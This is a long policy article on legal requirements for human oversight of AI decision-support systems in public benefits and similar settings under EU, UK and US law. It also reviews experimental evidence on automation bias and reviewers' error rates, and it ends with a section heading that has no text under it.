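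The right to an explanation under Article 86 still applies when a person signs the decision. A refused claimant could learn that the system had recommended refusal, that a caseworker had agreed, and that the reason was an income above the limit. If the income figure was wrong, she would know what to contest. But Article 86 does not entitle her to a second review or to know how long the caseworker spent on her file. To appeal, she has to rely on other law, usually national administrative law. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides a right to an explanation, and legislation may restrict the right.

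### Which systems, and from when

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that decide who gets public benefits. A provider can still conclude that its system is not high-risk if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Software that sorts incoming letters by subject might qualify for this exemption, but systems that profile people, such as software that scores claimants, never do. The provider makes the assessment itself. It must document the assessment before the sale and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment.

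Providers and deployers originally had to meet most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. Its preamble attributes the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory structures.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the high-risk list, including those for benefits, policing and migration | 2 December 2027 |
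| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems not intended for public authorities | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | After a significant change in design, and by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Parts of the EU's large border, visa and police databases, if on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

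Under *Article 111*, the August 2030 deadline for public authorities covers only high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules began to apply. Cooley, a law firm, describes it more broadly as the new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. A benefits agency that introduces a new stand-alone system in January 2028 has to comply from the first day, but if it introduces the same system in November 2027, it has until August 2030 unless someone changes the design significantly.

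The difference rewards an authority for buying early. It may also discourage improvement, since a provider that redesigns an old system to remove a serious fault could face the full set of duties sooner. Cooley adds that the grace period applies by type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling others of the same design without additional obligations. On that reading, the date the provider first sold the product may matter more than the date the authority bought it.

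The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so on paper the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. A claimant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably face the objection that those provisions did not yet apply.

### Guidelines and a draft standard

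The Commission must issue guidelines on applying the Act. These already had to cover Article 14, and the amending regulation added Article 26. The regulation also requires the Commission to pay particular attention to local public authorities, among others. It sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product law, but none for guidelines on human oversight. Cooley expects guidance and standards to keep developing until the duties begin.

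The standards could matter more to providers, because a provider that follows a "harmonised" European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one on human oversight, but its number has changed. An older project entry from ISS, the Serbian standards institute, shows that prEN 18229-1 once covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging, and human oversight had moved to prEN 18229-3.

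DIN, the German standards institute, published the new part as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. It is still a draft, so following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity. DIN describes it as intended mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A benefits agency that only uses a system is not the main audience, and a document written for every sector is unlikely to specify how long a caseworker needs for a disability claim.

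Outsiders also find it hard to follow how these standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The German edition of the draft costs at least €105.20.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The AI Act's duties do not apply yet, but Article 22 of the GDPR does. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need authorisation in law. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must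 at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Whether the rule applies then depends on the meaning of "solely". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority's paper on how to apply the rule, cites guidelines from European data protection authorities under which an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision to consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who sees only the system's summary therefore has a weak claim to be involved, even if they sign the decision.

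In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether Article 22 applies to a credit score as well as to the lending decision based on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the result to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score. It gave her the figure and an outline of the method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to the score because the bank made the decision.

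The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the person would have to ask the bank how the score was calculated, and the bank would not know.

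The judgment concerned contracts, but public authorities often work in a similar way. If a tax office scored claimants for risk of fraud and a separate benefits agency stopped payments whenever the score was high, the score itself could legally count as the decision, even if an official at the benefits agency signed off on it. The law is less clear when one authority both calculates the score and decides.

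The Court also did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". Agreement in almost every case was enough when banks used a credit score they had little means of checking. But careful caseworkers would also agree with an accurate system most of the time without drawing on it, so an authority that wants to show it falls outside Article 22 needs evidence of how its staff reach their decisions.

Article 22 makes a decision unlawful if nobody is meaningfully involved in it, unless an exception applies. Article 14 applies to a high-risk system whether or not a person makes the decision, and it concerns whether someone could notice and stop a harmful output. An agency can therefore satisfy the GDPR by claiming that a caseworker decided carefully, yet still have no one assigned to look for faults across cases.

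### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain has moved away from the general prohibition. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may take significant decisions by automated means alone more freely than before, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. In exchange, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards since 5 February 2026. The lawyer Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, lists them: people must be able to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. (He is not the Huq who wrote about a right to a human decision.)

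The safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. The statute sets no minimum time or amount of evidence.

Guidance from the data protection regulator, the ICO, adds some detail. In recruitment, its *Meaningful human involvement* requires a person to be involved in the decision on every candidate, "not just those who score highly". Helping to design or configure the scoring model is not enough. If the same approach applied to benefits, an agency could not have staff read only the claims the system favoured, let the rest fail automatically, and describe the whole process as human.

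Samiul Huq points out that the safeguards no longer apply once human involvement is meaningful, even if AI materially influenced the result. If one claimant is refused automatically and another is refused by a caseworker who looked at the file and followed the system, only the first has the specific rights under Article 22C. The second may still appeal under ordinary benefits law, but may never learn that an AI system was involved. The agency also saves work if it can describe a six-minute check as meaningful.

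*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, calls the law "patchy and confused" and lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. The committee found that the mere presence of a human is not enough. It also objects that developers can pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and are worse placed to find the risks.

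The committee recommends an AI Bill that would require deployers of systems with significant effects to disclose that they use AI and explain what for. This duty would help the second claimant. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also wants prior approval for high-risk systems, and duties of care along the whole supply chain that vary with each organisation's role. For now these are only recommendations. The government had two months to answer, and the deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

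### An official's duty to inquire

An older rule of British public law applies to officials whether or not they use a computer. In 1976 the House of Lords decided a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and had to select pupils before the new school year. The education secretary thought it could not do so in time because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He judged the council unreasonable and ordered it to carry out an earlier plan for comprehensive schools.

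The minister lost. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Samiul Huq argues that the same duty applies when an official relies on an AI recommendation, and that it then covers the system as well as the claimant. Officials should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable for the decision. How much they must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the output. In the invented agency, checking a claimant's documents would not be enough if nobody had asked how often the system made mistakes or which people those mistakes affected.

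This argument covers the decisions that Article 22C leaves out, but a claimant would find it hard to win with it. In a 2014 case about the remains of King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority decides how far to inquire. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, even if more inquiry would have been sensible. The Court of Appeal added in 2019 that relevant information matters more when an official has wider discretion. This may help a claimant more in a dispute about "good cause" than in one about an income limit.

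Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for decisions to which AI contributes significantly, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more the rationality of its decision depends on the system's reliability. Courts would have less to do under Huq's approach, but Craig's would help claimants more, because under the existing standard they have to prove irrationality when only the authority may know the system's error rate.

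### The United States and the Council of Europe

The United States has no general statute like the AI Act. Federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memorandum. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Adding human sign-off therefore does not exempt an agency from the memorandum, whereas a British authority can avoid Article 22C by adding meaningful human involvement.

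For such systems, agencies must carry out testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, training for operators, and human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". "Suitable" is no more exact than the European "effectively". People affected must have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum is also an instruction within the executive branch, so a later administration can easily replace it, as the current one replaced its predecessor's.

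State laws add some requirements. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a 2025 Virginia law that bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement". It treats this as one of the most minimal forms of human oversight. A Kentucky law of the same year makes human review of AI in the public sector depend on the system's risk or use.

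The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires states to ensure oversight suited to the context and its risks, and effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects human rights. Its explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of a safeguard. The convention leaves the form of that review to each state. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The UK has signed the convention but, as Rijo reports, had not ratified it by October 2026. The parliamentary committee wants the proposed AI Bill to give it full effect.

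### What, when and by whom?

In *"Human oversight" in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), Lena Enqvist, a legal scholar at Umeå University, examined what human oversight consists of, when it takes place and who performs it under the draft AI Act. She criticised how much the draft left to providers. The final Act is clearer than the Commission's proposal about who performs oversight, because the legislators added a duty for deployers to assign competent people with authority. It still leaves largely open what oversight consists of and when it takes place.

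The Act lists what overseers must be able to do, but not the steps they must take. A deployer can comply with the wording of Article 26 without telling its caseworkers which documents to read or when to override the system. The Court of Justice's 2022 judgment on airline passenger data and Canada's directive on automated decisions come closer to practical instructions.

Article 14 covers the whole period in which a system is in use but, outside biometric identification, does not specify whether someone must check an output before it takes effect. An agency that requires a signature on every decision and one that lets recommendations take effect after two days could both claim to comply. An agency that only audited past decisions would have a harder case, since overseers must be able to override an output "in any particular situation", but the Article does not expressly rule out this approach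 for every system.

No provision sets a threshold for "effective" oversight. The EDPS provides part of one by defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. Suppose caseworkers correct 50 of the 500 wrong recommendations each month but wrongly change 95 of the 9,500 correct ones. The number of errors rises from 500 to 545. If every error counts equally, this oversight fails the EDPS's definition, even if the caseworkers are competent and trained and have full authority to override. But the definition comes from guidance, and a court could read Article 14 differently.

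An agency would discover that it was in this position only by testing its overseers, which the Act does not expressly require. Providers must test the system against metrics they have set in advance and declare its accuracy. They can therefore show that 95% of recommendations are right without measuring the outcomes after caseworkers have dealt with them. A deployer that has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment must describe its oversight measures in it, but the description does not measure how well they work.

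The lack of a required review time may cause the most harm in practice, because an office under pressure cuts time first. If the agency cut review time from six minutes to three, it would break no explicit rule. A court or regulator might later find that the caseworkers no longer had the "necessary support", or that their involvement was no longer meaningful, but by then the agency would have decided thousands of claims.

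Responsibility for such a failure is hard to divide. Suppose the provider's instructions require a trained caseworker to review every recommendation. The agency follows them but allows six minutes per claim, and the caseworkers miss nine errors in ten. The agency can reply that it followed the instructions, and the provider can reply that its system allows effective oversight and that the agency chose the time limit. Both replies have some support in the Act. It lets the provider identify the oversight measures and the deployer, here the agency, organise the staff, but, as Corrêa and colleagues noted, it does not explicitly require them to work out the measures together.

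An agency that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use, takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 and may lack the engineers to fulfil them. Until guidelines or a court judgment settle how duties are divided between provider and agency, the purchase contract is the best place to divide them. An agency can ask the provider to state how much time per case, what information and what training its oversight measures require, and can refuse to buy if it cannot supply them.

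## Can people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Reviewers add errors as well as correcting them, as Huq objected, so the total after review depends on three numbers: the system's error rate (e), the detection rate (h) and the false override rate (f). The errors that overseers miss remain, and make up a share e(1−h) of all cases. The correct outputs that they wrongly change add a share (1−e)f. The error rate after review is therefore:

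e(1−h) + (1−e)f

Review reduces errors only if e·h exceeds (1−e)·f, which means that overseers correct more errors than they create.

In the invented benefits agency, e is 5%, or 500 wrong recommendations out of 10,000. Suppose the caseworkers have a detection rate of 40% and a false override rate of 3%. They correct 200 errors and miss 300, but they also wrongly change 285 of the 9,500 correct recommendations. The agency ends up with 585 errors, 85 more than if nobody had checked. If the false override rate falls to 1%, the caseworkers add only 95 errors and the total is 395.

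| What the caseworkers do | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every recommendation | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Correct 40% of the wrong ones, change 3% of the right ones | 300 | 285 | 585 |
| Correct 40% of the wrong ones, change 1% of the right ones | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| Override one recommendation in ten at random | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |

The formula gives all errors equal weight. An agency that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful grants could still prefer the result with 585 errors, if each correction matters at least 1.43 times as much as each new error. The formula also applies only when a claim has two possible outcomes, so that changing a wrong recommendation always makes it right. When a system calculates an amount, a caseworker can notice that the amount is wrong and replace it with another wrong amount.

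### An untested assumption

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that people are good at catching an AI system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and ten of these concern American risk scores for criminal justice or child welfare, where the promise of discretion is partly meant to reassure the scores' critics. The remaining seven texts call for "meaningful" human involvement.

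He then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover many of the most contested systems, because an official already makes the final decision. Discretion helps only if officials know when to use it, and most of the studies he reviewed suggest that they don't. People discount accurate recommendations and follow inaccurate ones. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

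Policies that call for meaningful human involvement usually require overseers to be able to override the system, to understand it, and to weigh all relevant information. Green finds that officials often have the power to override the system but use it badly. Explanations of the system seldom help, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

Some guidance treats frequent disagreement with the system as a sign that human involvement is real. This test is weak because random overrides would pass it, as the last row of the table above shows. Green objects that an agency that expects to need many overrides should improve the system or stop using it.

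His 41 documents are not a representative sample, because he deliberately included those on two controversial groups of risk tools. Part of his evidence comes from simulated cases, some decided by students or laypeople. Experiments with professionals better show what an agency can expect from its staff.

### Radiologists and an imaginary AI

Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. They had to assign each mammogram a category in BI-RADS, a standard system for reporting breast images, and were shown a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

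| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors after review if 30% of suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the review formula to the results, using the second column as the detection rate and 100% minus the first column as the false override rate. On these figures, only the very experienced radiologists would do better than the suggestions themselves, by about one percentage point. If the system were wrong in 5% of cases and both rates stayed the same, even their final answers would be wrong in about 20% of cases. The rates would probably change, though, because radiologists would overrule the system less often if they found it nearly always right. Also, choosing the wrong category does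 not always mean missing a cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning from October 2026, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying its figures directly to practice. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed product, but the researchers had simulated it, so the experiment measured how people respond to what they think is AI advice. The researchers also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the results don't show how many of the 12 images the same radiologists would have misjudged without any suggestion.

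Later work separates false alarms from misses. In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. In some scans, the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that expertise protects fully, but it is consistent with the mammography study's finding that expertise helps.

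Misses may be harder to correct, since no mark prompts the reader to look. AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI's suggestion missed the cancer. The readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. Similarly, a benefits caseworker who examines only the claims that the system marks as suspicious will never see the ones it should have marked.

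### Choosing between applicants

Discrimination is harder to catch than a misread scan, because it may be visible only across many decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct discrimination. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

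The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to do timed sums and to play a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed.

The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. The first decided alone, and the second received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third used a "generic" model that took both into account, strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so participants could see when the model lowered a woman's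 grade because of her gender.

The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, so the warning had no measurable effect. They followed neither closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the model. But even this weak influence changed which applicants they favoured. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. The fair model eliminated this gender gap, while the generic model reversed it, leading to discrimination against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

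Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Overseers can evidently disregard a system much of the time and still pass on its bias, because they do not selectively reject the biased recommendations. EU Policy Lab (2025), in a summary for policymakers, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. However, the experiment was a hard test of oversight, because the professionals saw a short table about each stranger and could not ask for a reference or talk to anyone, which left them little information for checking the model's grades.

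An experiment at the University of Washington also found that people adopt an AI system's bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Names and memberships signalled the candidates' race. Four of the five had equal credentials, so their qualifications gave no reason to favour one race, but the participants' choices still mirrored the bias in the suggestions.

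People may also follow advice mainly when it confirms a prejudice. In a 2023 article on public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe giving participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to go along with a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the advice, algorithm or person, made no significant difference.

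A single detection rate can hide this kind of selective trust. If the benefits agency's caseworkers correct 60% of the errors that affect one group of claimants and 20% of an equal number that affect another group, their overall rate is 40%.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

Unlike the radiologists, American judges often depart from algorithmic advice. Many courts use a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Green reports that judges in several jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release people before trial, and so detain more people than the tool advises. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

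*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises a study of Kentucky, where judges had discretion over whether to follow a risk-scoring tool. The study found two causes of a widening racial gap. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and judges overrode low or moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

These overrides may not be mistakes. A risk score leaves out some of what a judge must consider, and nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed an offence if released. But if judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently, the difference needs a justification, and it is not enough that the judges might have had good reasons they did not record.

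A risk score may influence a judge who never formally defers to it. In simulated cases that Green reviews, judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk assessment. People often did not realise their reasoning had changed, so asking overseers whether the system influences them is a poor way to find out.

Judges catch mistakes better in some circumstances than in others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts in which human error had made some sentencing recommendations wrong. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow those that were too low.

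### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

The best evidence in favour of human oversight comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to send a report of possible abuse or neglect for investigation. From August 2016, a tool used public records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm. If the predicted risk that a child would be taken into care was high enough, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wanted to drop it needed a supervisor's approval.

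A technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and show wrong scores. Most were close to the correct scores, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

The workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, against about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they sent on led to support from child welfare services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Where a correct score would have made the investigation mandatory, workers sent the case on about equally often whatever score was displayed, even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points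 too low.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, but also nearly as large a share of the correct ones (less than 34%). Such a small difference would ruin the invented benefits agency, but the two cases are not fully comparable, because the Allegheny score measured only one consideration. A worker who had heard the call could have good reason not to investigate a family with a correctly calculated high score.

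The workers did not simply ignore the tool, either. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards 71%. The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did so well, but they suggest some reasons. The workers heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also made these decisions before without a score. It is unclear whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, and Bainbridge's argument about fading skills is a reason to doubt it. Green mentions the Allegheny result as an exception and contrasts it with a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse.

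### Who is better alone?

Anyone can pick single experiments to support either view of human oversight. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and both together.

In the pooled results, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a medium to large effect. A standard deviation measures how widely results vary. People with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 article on the language people use about AI, people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies.

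An agency that gives AI to caseworkers who previously worked without it should look at the first comparison, which is encouraging. An agency that has an accurate system and is considering adding a human check should compare the combination with the system alone. That comparison is less favourable, especially for decisions. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination showed a loss of 0.27 against whichever did better alone, the person or the system.

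The result depends heavily on whether people or the AI perform better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that kept the AI's accuracy and the screen the same across different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
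| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when the machine. If so, oversight improves accuracy least where agencies have the strongest reason to buy a system, because they usually buy systems they expect to outperform their staff.

Caseworkers who are worse than the system on average may still be better at some claims, such as those of self-employed people, whose income the system misreads. The agency could then give those claims to caseworkers from the start. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided tasks between people and AI in advance. The average result was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

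The experiments also varied so much that the averages cannot predict what will happen in a particular office. The experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality, and most participants made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. That arrangement resembles decision support in a public authority, but the researchers' tasks may not resemble an authority's work.

### Language models

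Most of this evidence concerns systems that produce a score, a category or a mark on an image. A language model can also give written reasons for its recommendation and summarise the file behind it. If a caseworker checks the recommendation against only that summary, they will not see anything the summary left out.

*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that generative models increase automation bias, because their fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the output deserves. But none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. The size of any effect is unknown, and the figures from the mammography experiment do not show how large it would be.

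Trials of language models often test whether the model improves people's work overall, rather than how often people catch its mistakes. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a trial in which nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected heart muscle disease. Each patient had one assessment with a medical language model and one without. This kind of comparison does not by itself measure how often doctors reject the model's wrong answers. To measure that, researchers must identify the wrong answers and count how many the doctors reject.

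### Something to check against

The Allegheny screeners did better than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most plausibly because they had independent evidence from the call and the original records. The professionals had only the same few facts as the model and their own preferences.

Whether people catch a mistake also depends on the type of question the system answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where people could in principle find the right answer now, from prediction, where the answer lies in the future. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks and algorithm aversion in predictive ones. A caseworker can check a claimant's current income against a payslip, but no document shows whether the claimant will commit fraud next year. Oversight is therefore more likely to catch a factual error than a bad prediction, although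 a caseworker can still discover that a prediction rests on a false record.

Familiar errors are easier to catch too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake. But in the invented agency, each caseworker sees misread self-employed claims too rarely for the pattern to be obvious, so somebody may have to point it out.

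### Why explanations disappoint

When Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of experiments, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The EDPS recommends that systems provide both a clear rationale for each output and a confidence score that shows how reliable it is. The AI Act also expects overseers to be able to interpret a system's output.

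Explanations can make people worse at catching an AI system's mistakes. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations, and another in which people trusted explanations that had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Showing people a model's internal workings also made them less able to detect and correct its errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped users understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

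An explanation can be clear even when it relies on a wrong fact. "Refused because monthly income is €2,400, above the limit" is just as clear if the true income is €1,400. The caseworker needs the payslip to find the error, so the explanation is useful if it prompts them to check the payslip, but harmful if it makes checking seem unnecessary.

The tool in Allegheny County displayed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had also displayed the inputs, workers might have noticed that some were wrong, but they might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. The pooled result for explanations is an average over many designs, so some kinds of explanation could still help with some tasks. But the result does mean that providers can't show that overseers will catch more errors just by adding explanations.

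### Deciding before seeing the answer

Green is more hopeful about asking people to reach a preliminary decision before they see the system's suggestion. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think about the case before they can defer to the system. He cites experiments in which it improved the joint performance of people and algorithms.

The improvement could come from reviewing the claims on which the caseworkers and the system disagree. Suppose the invented agency's caseworkers first assess every claim unaided, get 90% right, and make errors that are unrelated to the system's. They will disagree with the system on 1,400 of the 10,000 claims, of which the system gets 450 wrong and the caseworkers get 950 wrong. Always trusting the caseworkers would leave 1,000 errors, and always trusting the system would leave 500. If somebody reviewed the disputed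 claims and settled them all correctly, only 50 errors would remain, on the claims that both got wrong.

This is an optimistic case. Claims that are difficult for people are often difficult for machines too, so their errors will overlap more, and a closer look will not settle every dispute correctly. The method also requires a full assessment of every claim, which uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

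*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people change their answer when advice conflicts with it. It compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with members of the public. Both groups received advice from an AI system or a human analyst with high or low confidence. The cadets switched their answers less often than the public in every condition. People switched least when the advice came from a human analyst with low confidence, which the paper interprets as a general leaning towards automation.

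The cadets' training may explain their restraint, but the experiment did not establish this. Less switching does not necessarily mean better oversight, since a person who never switches rejects good advice along with bad. The paper cites research by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias get people to question the output and verify it independently.

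### Time and the employer's wishes

Studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggest that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely too much on decision support. Having to answer for one's decisions reduces automation bias. None of the experiments above measured how the detection rate changes when people have less time for each case, so an agency that wants to know whether six minutes is enough will have to test that limit on its own claims.

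The EDPS notes that overseers may accept an output they doubt because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. A caseworker is personally responsible for overriding a correct recommendation but can partly blame the system after accepting a wrong one. Extra approval steps do not always prevent overrides, however. The Allegheny workers dropped about a third of the "mandatory" cases even though this required a supervisor's approval.

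After the hiring and lending experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals and held small workshops. The participants saw themselves as representatives of their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair when the two conflicted. They also wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's had been right.

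Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest a cause of uncorrected errors that better screens and more training would not remove. An overseer may recognise that a recommendation is discriminatory and accept it anyway because they believe the employer wants it.

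## Why has human review failed in public programmes?

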